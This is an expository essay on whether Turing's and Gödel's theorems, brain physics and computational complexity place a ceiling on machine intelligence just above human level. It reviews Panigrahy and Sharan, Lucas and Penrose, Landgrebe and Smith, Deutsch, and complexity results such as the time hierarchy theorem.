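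Now let A be a system that checks programs. For each program it outputs "well-behaved" if the program always stops, "not well-behaved" if it doesn't, or "don't know". For the moment, suppose that A itself always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. We can then write a program Q with three steps:

1. Run A on the text of Q.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. If A outputs anything else, stop.

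Q is close to the program D from the halting proof, except that A may decline to answer. If A outputs "well-behaved", Q loops forever and A is wrong. If A outputs "not well-behaved", Q stops and A is wrong again. An accurate A therefore has to output "don't know", and Q then stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q is well-behaved. They have solved a case that A can't, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

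The full proof doesn't need A to finish every time or to be consistent from one run to the next. It uses a program that takes as input another program P and a record of every step A took when checking P. If the record is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", the program runs P on the same two inputs and adds "Not" to the front of whatever P outputs. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, every program A approves finishes, so this program always finishes too.

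But A can't approve it. Suppose it did, and someone gave the program its own text along with the record of A's approval. The program would have to output its own output with "Not" in front. No output fits that description, so the program would never finish, and A would have been wrong. The argument applies to any record A could produce, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of answering "well-behaved" would make a randomised A inaccurate.

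Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning. They treat each stage of a program's run as a position, each step as a move, and the point where the program halts as the goal. For any accurate and trusted system, there is a planning problem that people can prove unsolvable in a few lines but for which the system outputs "don't know". A similar proof covers other facts about what programs do, such as whether they ever enter a harmful state, as long as the system itself always halts and never enters a harmful state.

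They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy. Suppose A may answer "halts" with some probability, and we ask only that this probability be within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting. We can write a program that runs A on its own code many times to estimate how often A answers "halts". The program loops if that answer comes up in more than half of the runs and stops if it comes up in fewer than half. If A's probability of answering "halts" is at least half, the program stops at most one time in ten, and if it is lower, the program stops at least 99% of the time. A is off by more than 0.25 in both cases, so it can never answer "halts" for this program, even though the program nearly always halts.

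### The version with a time limit

Another version concerns questions that a program can always settle, given enough time. We give A a program and a limit of T steps, and ask whether the program stops within the limit. The program we choose runs A on this same question. The program stops if A answers that the program does not stop within T steps, and loops forever if A answers anything else.

If A is accurate, this program doesn't stop within T steps, because it stops only after A correctly outputs that it won't stop within T steps. Let c be the small number of steps the program takes apart from running A. If A gave that output within T − c steps, the program would stop within T steps, and the output would be false. So an accurate A that runs for at most T − c steps has to output "don't know".

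If T is a trillion, A needs about a trillion steps to answer a question that people who trust it can settle in one paragraph. A is slow only because its answer helps to cause the event it has to predict, although the delay looks like a relative limit that is very unfavourable to machines. Once more than T steps have passed, A can give the correct answer.

### The same construction turned on a person

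In these proofs, people contribute only the assumption that A is accurate. The remaining steps are short and mechanical, and a system that could print theorems as well as verdicts could prove "if A is accurate, then Q stops" about itself. This conditional closely resembles Con(T) → G in Gödel's second theorem. If A also assumed its own accuracy and answered "well-behaved", it would be wrong.

Suppose a mathematician, Anna, judges programs, and a program can reproduce her judgements. This program gives her a week for each question and outputs "don't know" if she hasn't answered by then. Suppose we also replace A with this program in Q. If Anna is accurate, she will never judge the new Q to be well-behaved, but colleagues who trust her can prove that it is. By the paper's definition, Anna is therefore not a human-level reasoner.

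This assumes that a program can reproduce Anna's judgements, which some philosophers deny. An example with a lamp supports a similar point without that assumption. Suppose someone in the room with Anna will switch on a lamp in one minute unless she has said that it will come on. The lamp will stay off if she says it will come on, and it will come on if she says it won't, so she can avoid a mistake only by keeping quiet. Anyone who trusts her to do so can predict that the lamp will come on, and so could a machine.

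A second machine, B, can also take the place of the people in the original proof. If B has "A is accurate" among its axioms, it can prove in the same few lines that Q stops. B could be a copy of A with only that axiom added. Panigrahy and Sharan discuss improving A in this way, and reply that the improved system will have a new version of Q that it can't solve. That is true, but if a program can reproduce Anna's judgements, there is also a version of Q that she can't solve.

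(Two reasoners can't both do this to each other without restriction. If each took everything the other proves to be true, each could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem both would be inconsistent. Who solves whose question therefore depends on who starts out with the assumption.)

The proof also sets a lower standard for people than for A, because A must never be wrong, while people may assume without proof that A is accurate. If A has a hidden flaw and outputs "well-behaved" for Q, then Q loops forever, and the people who trusted A have reached a false conclusion. To meet A's standard, they would need to be certain that A is accurate before they answered. Nobody can be certain of that for today's large language models, which make mistakes. The theorem doesn't rule out an inaccurate system that reasons as well as a human.

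In the simple version, A's failure even depends on how someone has written the program. Suppose we copy Q and add a comment to the copy, but leave it running A on the text of the original. The copy does exactly what Q does. But the proof doesn't apply to it, because the copy no longer reacts to A's verdict on the copy itself. An accurate A is free to answer that it is well-behaved. (The full proof, with its records of A's steps, closes this gap.)

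Panigrahy and Sharan say that their goal is not "to argue for strict superiority of human reasoning over AI". They distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose because it concerns only systems that are accurate and trusted. They accept that such systems could still solve many interesting problems. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that refer to the system checking them may appear in practice once AI is general enough. An AI that reviews a company's software might well have to check code that calls the same AI. Even then, their proof would apply only to code that acts against the AI's verdict.

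A system could fail on Q and still outperform everyone at medicine, engineering and the rest of mathematics. It wouldn't be a human-level reasoner by the paper's definition, but it could still be a superintelligence in the usual sense, for which the paper quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Proofs in which any computer would do

Some papers with "superintelligence" or "AI" in the title prove things about computers in general. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) begins with an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans, but its formal definition requires only a programmable machine that takes in the state of the world, acts on the world, and can simulate a universal Turing machine. A laptop connected to the internet meets this definition if we ignore its limited memory. A person can do the simulating too, and the paper quotes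 Turing's 1948 remark that a sufficiently disciplined "man provided with paper, pencil, and rubber" is in effect a universal machine.

The proof assumes that a checker can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. For any program p, one can write a new program that runs p in isolation and then harms people. The new program harms people exactly when p halts, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

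The proof does not depend on how intelligent a machine is. It also rules out a perfect checker for every program that might run on a laptop, or for every set of written instructions that a person might follow. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that we use smartphones every day without such a guarantee, and that their result only excludes a single algorithm that works in every case. They suggest that the best we can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate. They doubt that our confidence in ordinary software would carry over to a superintelligence, which is a reasonable worry but not a consequence of the theorem.

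They also warn that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem also applies to adding two numbers correctly, and we can still prove that a particular calculator program does this. We can also test how well a particular machine does at chess or chemistry.

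Buono's September 2026 draft, *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, makes a broader claim that covers any "finite syntactic system", which consists of finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting one expression as another. He argues that if such a system is consistent and can encode statements about itself, there is a theorem about its own limits that it can't derive.

His example of a limit uses two rules for addition, where s(x) means the number after x:

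0 + x → x

s(x) + y → s(x + y)

These rules can add any two particular numbers. But if a and b are new symbols for unspecified numbers, neither rule applies to a + b, so the system can never turn a + b into b + a, although the two are equal for all whole numbers.

Buono treats a language model as a system of this kind. If its weights are fixed and it always chooses the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), it amounts to an enormous but finite table, with one rule for each possible context. He concludes that an AI system can't come to understand its fundamental limits by itself, and that anything it outputs about them must have come from outside.

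The argument has serious gaps. Buono concedes that a language model alone may not be expressive enough for his theorem to apply, and he relies on combining it with a proof checker. He also states that a program can decide whether a given statement is derivable, because it can list all the derivations. Listing them will eventually confirm that a statement is derivable if it is, but may never confirm that it isn't. No program can decide derivability in every case for a consistent system with enough arithmetic.

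Buono raises the objection that humans are also finite and so have the same limit. He calls it "correct in its essential spirit" and replies that he never meant to show that language models are more limited than people. But this concession makes his conclusion about AI hard to accept, because if being finite prevented a reasoner from discovering that reasoners of its kind have limits, it would have prevented Gödel from doing so in 1931.

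## Whether human minds are bound by the same theorems

The reply that people and machines share the same limits assumes that human thinking is a form of computation. If it isn't, Turing's theorem still applies to every program but may not apply to us. Some very able people have believed that human minds are exempt, and a few tried to prove this from Gödel's theorems.

### Turing's answer to the mathematical objection

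In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing imagined questioning a machine. Some of the questions describe a computer and ask whether that computer will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the computer described bears a certain relation to the machine being questioned, the machine will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing's opponents argued that the human intellect doesn't share this disability, and he called their argument the mathematical objection.

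Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits these theorems place on machines. He still took the objection seriously, because he thought the feeling of superiority we get from catching a machine in an error is genuine. But he pointed out that we often give wrong answers ourselves, and that each victory is over only one machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on.

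For every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Similarly, for every machine there might be a person who outdoes it on some question, without any one person outdoing every machine. The objection works only if one person can outdo them all.

Turing also noticed that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes. He said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added in a 1948 report that intelligence doesn't require infallibility. According to an abstract by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini in Chalmers and Bourget's bibliography *Godelian arguments*, Turing saw no upper bound on the truths mathematicians can prove, because they can invent new methods of proof. Turing thought a machine could learn to do the same.

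### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but in a 1951 lecture he claimed to have shown only that at least one of two things must be true. Either no machine can match what the human mind can prove in mathematics, or there are truths of arithmetic that no human could ever prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls this Gödel's disjunction and reports that Gödel considered it a "mathematically established fact".

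Let K be the set of all arithmetical statements that an idealised human mind could ever prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose some program lists exactly the statements in K. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true arithmetical statement that isn't on the list. The mind can't prove that statement, because it isn't in K, and can't disprove it, because the mind proves only truths. So if such a program exists, neither it nor the mind can prove every arithmetical truth.

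Gödel thought that human reason could settle every mathematical question, which would mean that no program matches it. He expected a proof of this once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. But he also thought that the brain appeared to be a finite machine. He concluded that if the mind surpassed every such machine, its workings could not be just those of the brain.

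### Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem alone shows that minds aren't machines. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove.
2. There is then a formal system F whose theorems are exactly the machine's outputs.
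3. F contains arithmetic, and it is consistent because the mathematician's reasoning is consistent.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, F doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G.
5. The mathematician can see that G is true.
6. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the machine can't, which contradicts step 1.

The trouble is in step 5. Suppose someone gives Anna, the mathematician from the lamp example, a ten-million-line program and says it describes her mathematical reasoning perfectly. She can prove that if the program is consistent, then G is true, but so can the program. To assert G itself, she must know that the program never proves a contradiction. If the program does describe her, that means knowing that her own reasoning is consistent.

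The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, against Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that such reasoning could show at most that if I am a machine, I can't know which one. Gödel had already accepted that a finite rule might produce everything the mind can prove, but said that we could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct.

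Lucas replied that Benacerraf had missed the point. The abstract of his reply, which Chalmers and Bourget reprint, describes his argument as "a schema of disproof for any particular version of mechanism". His opponent must first name a machine, and Lucas then shows where it fails. But his opponent can believe that some program matches the mind without being able to name it, just as we know that a correct table of halting programs exists without being able to fill it in. She can also name a program and admit that she doesn't know whether it is consistent.

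Even if Lucas could find the Gödel sentence of every machine that anyone named, another machine might be able to do the same. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1967 that if a person has a definite method for finding these sentences, a program could follow it too.

Koellner tested whether Lucas's side would succeed under very generous assumptions. In his formal system, the idealised mind knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. It knows only truths, and it knows that it knows them. This system proves Gödel's disjunction, but it can't prove that the mind is not a machine. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showed that adding the claim that some machine matches the mind doesn't create a contradiction. In Carlson's version, the mind even knows that it is a machine, though it doesn't know which one.

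Feferman found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) lists many technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose wrote that adding a consistent system's own consistency as an axiom always gives another consistent system, which is false, as the example with Peano arithmetic showed. Feferman didn't think these errors were enough to refute Penrose's case, because it needs only the first half of Gödel's first theorem.

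### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, in which Anna doesn't have to inspect the program. She supposes that she is F. Since she trusts her own reasoning to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, she concludes that F is sound. A larger system, F′, contains everything she could conclude by supposing that she is F. If she is F, then F′ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. But Anna reached this conclusion by supposing that she is F, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. No sound system can do that, so Anna isn't F, whatever F is.

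Chalmers reviewed the book in 1995 and found this argument more interesting than the familiar one. But he thought it failed because Anna claims to know that her own reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. The contradiction therefore can't be evidence that she isn't one. The sentence "Anna will never know that this sentence is true" shows how the problem arises. If she knew it, it would be true, and so she wouldn't know it. So she doesn't know it, and the sentence is true. But Anna can follow this reasoning too, so she does know it.

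Later work has tried to find a consistent setting for Penrose's argument. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, builds a theory in which statements about truth can themselves be true or false, as the argument requires. In this theory, Gödel's disjunction is provable but neither half of it can be proved or refuted, and Penrose's argument is invalid. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature the paper calls pathological.

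### People who make mistakes

These arguments all assume a mind that never contradicts itself, and real mathematicians fall short of this. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. The computer scientists Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in a 1998 reply to Penrose that to know a system's Gödel sentence is true, you must already know that the system is consistent, and that people can't prove this about themselves. Penrose answered objections of this kind by saying that mathematicians can correct their slips, and that he meant only the truths they would regard as unassailable. But then his argument is about an ideal mathematician, whose consistency we have no way of checking.

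Human fallibility is also a problem for the claim that Gödel's theorem limits people, because the theorem doesn't apply to an inconsistent reasoner. Charlesworth (2019) addresses this problem in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*. He cites experiments on estimating magnitudes in which a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000%. He then applies his own theorem, which covers any agent, however unreliable, including a whole group of people.

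Suppose we give the agent a program P and ask it to choose between "P halts" and "P never halts". Charlesworth's theorem implies that if some program can reproduce the agent's answers, then there is some P for which the agent never chooses correctly. The proof is essentially the halting proof, with that program in place of H.

The requirement to choose between opposites matters because, without it, an agent could accept every truth of arithmetic by answering "true" to every statement, including the false ones. An agent that has to choose between "P halts" and "P never halts" can't accept both.

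The theorem doesn't require people to be infallible, but it also doesn't show that a program can reproduce anyone's answers. It is less informative about mortals than it sounds, because their blind spot might be a question too long to read in a lifetime. Even a person with unlimited time would have the same kind of blind spot as a computer if a program could reproduce their answers.

### Landgrebe and Smith on minds that nobody can model

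Landgrebe and Smith reach a similar conclusion to Lucas and Penrose without using Gödel's theorem. They argue that computers can only carry out mathematical models, and that nobody can adequately model human intelligence. In an early version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they focused on conversation, claiming that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and therefore no program that emulates it. Since general intelligence requires the ability to converse, they concluded, no machine can have it.

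Their October 2026 paper relies on the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which following one case for a long time doesn't reveal the average over all cases. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a bet that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average player has more than 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of it.

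(It is easy to write a program that models this bet, and Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't represent real complex systems.)

They then apply the idea to machine learning. A system that did well on its training data is guaranteed to do well on new data only if both come from the same distribution. They argue that human life never provides such a fixed distribution, so good results in training can't guarantee success in the world.

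Landgrebe and Smith are right that a computer that learns from the past is not guaranteed to handle new situations, but neither are people, who also learn from the past. Landgrebe and Smith hold that brains can respond adequately to such situations, and this is what they mean by intelligence. They are also materialists, so on their view the brain is a physical object that already does what they say no computer will ever do. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it.

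Landgrebe and Smith reply that a faithful simulation of a brain would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could measure all this. This is a good reason to doubt that we could copy a particular brain atom by atom, but a much weaker reason to think that no program could be as intelligent as a brain.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist who is Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, makes a similar point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes between not knowing how to do something and its being logically impossible. Turing proved that a program that solves the halting problem is logically impossible, but Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof about AI. They argue from the limits of known mathematics and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg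 to rule out the mathematical revolution that would be needed. Rapaport replies that people could have ruled out calculus in the same way before it was invented.

Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be perfect. A self-driving car is safer than a human driver if it causes fewer serious accidents, even if it can't predict everything that happens on the road. People use partial models too, and Rapaport suggests that a mind that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

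Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. But weather models already make predictions that no unaided person can, so an imperfect model can outperform a person without containing a model of that person.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the tests used to measure AI. They report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They accept that flawed tests don't prove their thesis, but they predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. The exact rules that Gemini helped to find for six-state Turing machines look like a counterexample, although they come from mathematics rather than the open-ended situations that Landgrebe and Smith care about most.

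### If brains compute, and if they don't

If brains compute, people face every limit that Turing and Gödel proved for programs, so those limits cannot place a ceiling just above humans.

If brains can do something no Turing machine can, digital computers might never match us on the tasks that need this ability, however fast they become. This would keep them below human level on those tasks rather than stop them just above it. Computers could still greatly surpass us at everything else. They might even surpass us at mathematics, because Gödel, Lucas and Penrose were concerned with what a mind can prove in principle. The idealised mind in Koellner's system knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Real mathematicians prove a finite number of theorems, and a program might prove all of those and many more.

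The barrier would also apply only to digital computers. If the physics of the brain allows it to do something uncomputable, engineers could in principle build another device that uses the same physics. Penrose accepted this in *Shadows of the Mind*. He denied that a computer could be genuinely intelligent but allowed that some other kind of device might be. Such a device could be larger than a brain and run for longer than a human lifetime.

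Turing had described something of this kind in his 1938 doctoral thesis. His "O-machines" are ordinary computers with an added oracle, a part that answers questions no program can. If the oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, the O-machine can too. But by the same proof as before, no O-machine with this oracle can determine, for every such machine, whether it halts. So if brains contain an oracle, people and the machines that copy it would share a limit one level up, and we could learn no more from that limit about the distance between them than we can from the original one.

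If the mind isn't physical, as Gödel was inclined to believe, then perhaps no device could reproduce it. But that would again leave machines below people in some respects, and it wouldn't place a ceiling just above human ability.

### Evidence about brains and physics

Watching what people do can't settle whether the same theorems apply to human minds, since a large enough lookup table could give all the same responses. The evidence has to come from what brains are made of and how they work.

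Quantum effects alone wouldn't make the brain uncomputable. An ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics to any accuracy, although it may take enormously long. Quantum computers also compute the same functions as Turing machines. Penrose therefore needed new physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. He proposed that gravity makes quantum states collapse in a way that is neither random nor computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that brains use this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

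For this theory to work, quantum states must survive long enough in a warm brain, and gravity must cause their collapse. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural activity takes a thousandth of a second or more. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions and estimated that the states could last up to a ten-thousandth of a second. In 2020 physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked for the faint radiation that gravity-induced collapse should produce, and their results ruled out the simplest version of the idea.

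The theory still has defenders. In 2024 the neuroscientist Michael Wiest and his colleagues reported that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas if they were first given a drug that binds to microtubules. Wiest argued in 2025 that results like this support the quantum theory. Such results suggest that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but they aren't evidence that anything in the brain is uncomputable.

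Randomness does little to free human minds from these limits. The physicist Taner Edis argued in 1998 that people might use randomness to escape the limits of fixed rules, but that machines could easily do the same with a random number generator. Even then, random choices don't let a machine reliably solve the halting problem.

More recently, Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues argued in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) that physics itself goes beyond computation. They reason from Gödel's theorem that no algorithm could fully describe the universe, so the universe can't be a computer simulation. But a program can run a world without being able to answer every question about its future. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, runs on any laptop, yet no program can determine, for every starting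 pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Likewise, a program might be able to run a brain even if no program could answer every question about what that brain will do.

Simulations of nervous systems give more direct evidence. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of a fruit fly's whole brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. The model treats each neuron very crudely, as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. It still correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding. Nothing in the model required uncomputable physics, though this is only weak evidence about Anna, because a fly doesn't do mathematics.

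## Limits on time, memory and energy

If brains compute, they do so with a limited number of cells and within a lifetime. Every real computer also has limited memory and time, and this changes which limits matter. A program with only N bits to work with, including the bits that record its place in its own instructions, can form at most 2ᴺ patterns. If it receives nothing from outside and is still running after 2ᴺ steps, it has repeated a pattern and will loop forever. In principle, larger computers can therefore solve the halting problem for smaller ones. A computer with about twice the memory can run the program, count its steps and, if it is still running after 2ᴺ of them, report that it will never stop.

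In practice, the count is too large even for a small N. For 300 bits, or about 40 letters of text, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A supercomputer that takes 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 2 × 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The obstacle here is time rather than Turing's theorem, and one reasoner can have more time and memory than another.

### People as universal explainers

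Deutsch thinks people are already at the top in the sense that matters. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible, because a universal computer could simulate a brain if it had enough time and memory. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that the most a program could be is an AGI, because it can't exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine.

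Universality alone doesn't rank minds or machines, but Deutsch's full argument is stronger because it is about explanations. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can add more, as people have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no automation could supply, then part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

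Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, that the same reasoning covers specialised parts of the brain. If some insight depended on brain tissue you were born without, a computer wired into its place could give you that insight, because the tissue takes in signals and sends out others, and a computer could do the same job. Deutsch concludes that people and AGIs have the same range of possible thoughts.

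This makes it hard to name a truth that people could never reach. But the people in the argument may need a great deal of extra hardware. Deutsch says that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use it to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and until someone does, the machine is ahead. A theory could also be too large for an unaided brain without being supernatural. One participant in the online discussion argued that limited memory effectively limits which theories we can entertain, and that AIs, though also finite, might have less restrictive limits.

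We also can't infer much about performance from a shared range. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they could learn to, though they might first have to absorb much of a different culture. He attributes such gaps to software rather than hardware. If he is right, software alone can create the gap between someone who can't read a driving licence and someone who founds a branch of physics, and better software might put a machine just as far ahead of that physicist.

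### How much difference speed and memory make

Deutsch concedes a lot by allowing for differences in "only speed and memory." A machine that thinks exactly like a good engineer but a million times faster would do a year of the engineer's thinking in 32 seconds and about 2,700 years of it in a day. The engineer could in principle reach every one of the machine's conclusions, but would die long before reaching most of them.

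Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that a large enough gap in memory can look like a difference in kind. Computer scientists sort idealised machines into classes by the memory they can use. A machine needs memory that can grow to check the brackets in every possible formula, because one with a fixed memory loses count once too many are open. Yampolskiy compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that holds a trillion. That machine's memory is also finite, but no formula anyone would write could exhaust it, so it behaves like a machine whose memory can grow.

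People can write things down, but reading a trillion notes once, at one a second, would take 31,700 years. Deutsch would have a computer read them, which works well if the computer can produce a short report. Yampolskiy doubts that it always can. His example is a program that decides on loans by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation of a decision would be a copy of the program, and one that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate.

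In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 either red or blue, at least one set of three numbers with a² + b² = c² must share a colour. The proof filled 200 terabytes and would take more than 200,000 years to read at 30 characters a second. A person can follow any single step, and a program can check them all, but nobody can hold the whole argument in their head. Deutsch could fairly reply that the proof is a long calculation and not an explanation. There is still no clear example of an explanation that a machine has understood and no human could.

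Fast thinking helps less when the world is slow. Pinker pointed out to Deutsch that nobody can know whether a treatment works without running trials, and Deutsch agreed that experiments take time however fast a machine thinks. A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work inspired in the 1960s gives the size of the effect. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project, and a machine thinks s times faster, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

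1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new drug takes two years of thought and eight years of trials. A machine that thinks a million times faster finishes in eight years and about a minute, which is only 25% faster overall. This comes closer to a ceiling just above humans than anything in computability theory does. But it limits the pace of work in fields with slow experiments, and it hardly affects mathematics or programming, where p is close to 1. Even in medicine, a machine could outperform humans by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a machine whose candidates failed only eight times in ten would double the number of successes without shortening any trial.

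### More time always solves something new

There is no amount of time after which more time stops being useful. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem. Let n be the length of the input, and let f and g be two time limits that depend on n. Leaving aside some oddly behaved functions, the theorem in its modern form is this:

If g(n) × log g(n) grows more slowly than f(n), some problem can be solved in about f(n) steps but not in g(n) steps.

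For example, some problems take n³ steps and can't be solved in n².

The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. It uses a program D that takes the text of any program p, runs p on that text for as long as f(n) allows, and gives the opposite answer if p finishes. D always finishes in about f(n) steps. Suppose some program solved the same problem as D within g(n) steps. Given that program's text, D would have time to run it to the end, even with the overhead of simulating it, and would then give the opposite answer. (D might run out of time if the text is short, but we can lengthen the program with comments.) So no program can solve D's problem within g(n) steps.

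D's problem is artificial, but similar reasoning applies to natural ones. One is to decide which statements are true in Presburger arithmetic, the addition-only system. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that, for some constant c above zero, any program that does this will need at least this many steps for some statements of length n:

2^(2^(cn))

A machine with more time can therefore settle longer statements, and however much time it has, some statements will need more. But each time a statement grows by a fixed number of symbols, the minimum number of steps is squared, so a million steps becomes a trillion, and then a trillion trillion.

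### When difficulty grows faster than speed

The best complexity-based case for a cap is based on the growth in the time and memory a problem needs as it gets larger. Walsh argues that even exponential improvements in computers cannot overcome this growth, known as computational complexity. The table shows how much a million-fold speed-up helps a machine that could previously handle problems of size 50.

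| Steps needed at size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50,000,000 |
| n² | 50 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 69 |
| n! | 50 | 53 |

If a problem of size n takes n² steps, a machine that is a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times larger in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, each doubling of speed adds only one to the size, so the same speed-up adds about 20.

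Many practical problems seem to belong near the bottom of the table. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay by Keith Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, gives three examples. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Another problem is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. The third, SAT, asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. These problems are NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. Adams admits that a fast way might exist, since nobody has proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that rules it out, but he notes that nearly all experts believe the conjecture.

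Adams expects hard problems to limit a superintelligence just as they limit us, and he finds this reassuring, but he doesn't claim that machines will stop near our level. A ceiling just above humans would also require that nearly everything worth doing gets exponentially harder with size, and that people already use close to the best methods and have enough computing power.

The last condition fails for an unaided person. Someone who took one step a second through a 40-year career would take about 3 × 10⁸ steps, enough to solve a problem of size 28 if size n takes 2ⁿ steps. A supercomputer taking 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach size 84 in a year by the same method. A civilisation that owned the supercomputer would also reach 84. Even a small lead can decide a contest, as when one chess player sees slightly further ahead than the other.

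The other conditions are doubtful too, because complexity theory mostly describes the worst case. An NP-complete problem may have some very hard instances and many easy ones. For example, there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers red and blue, too many for any computer to try. Heule and his colleagues turned the question into SAT formulas and used their structure to rule out vast numbers of colourings at once, which took a supercomputer about two days.

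A nearly perfect answer is often good enough. After years of research, nobody knows the shortest route through all 1,904,711 places in a travelling salesman problem that spans the world, but the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route that is at most 0.05% longer. Better algorithms can also matter more than faster computers. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster computers and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

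Walsh accepts that much of AI relies on shortcuts of this kind, but he adds that there are limits to how good they can be. Johan Håstad proved one such limit in the 1990s. It concerns SAT formulas made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", with three different variables in each. If we toss a coin to set each variable, a clause fails only when all three parts fail, so on average seven clauses in eight come out true. Håstad showed that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than that, even for formulas whose clauses can all be true together. A superintelligence would face the same limit, though it might do far better on most of the formulas it actually met.

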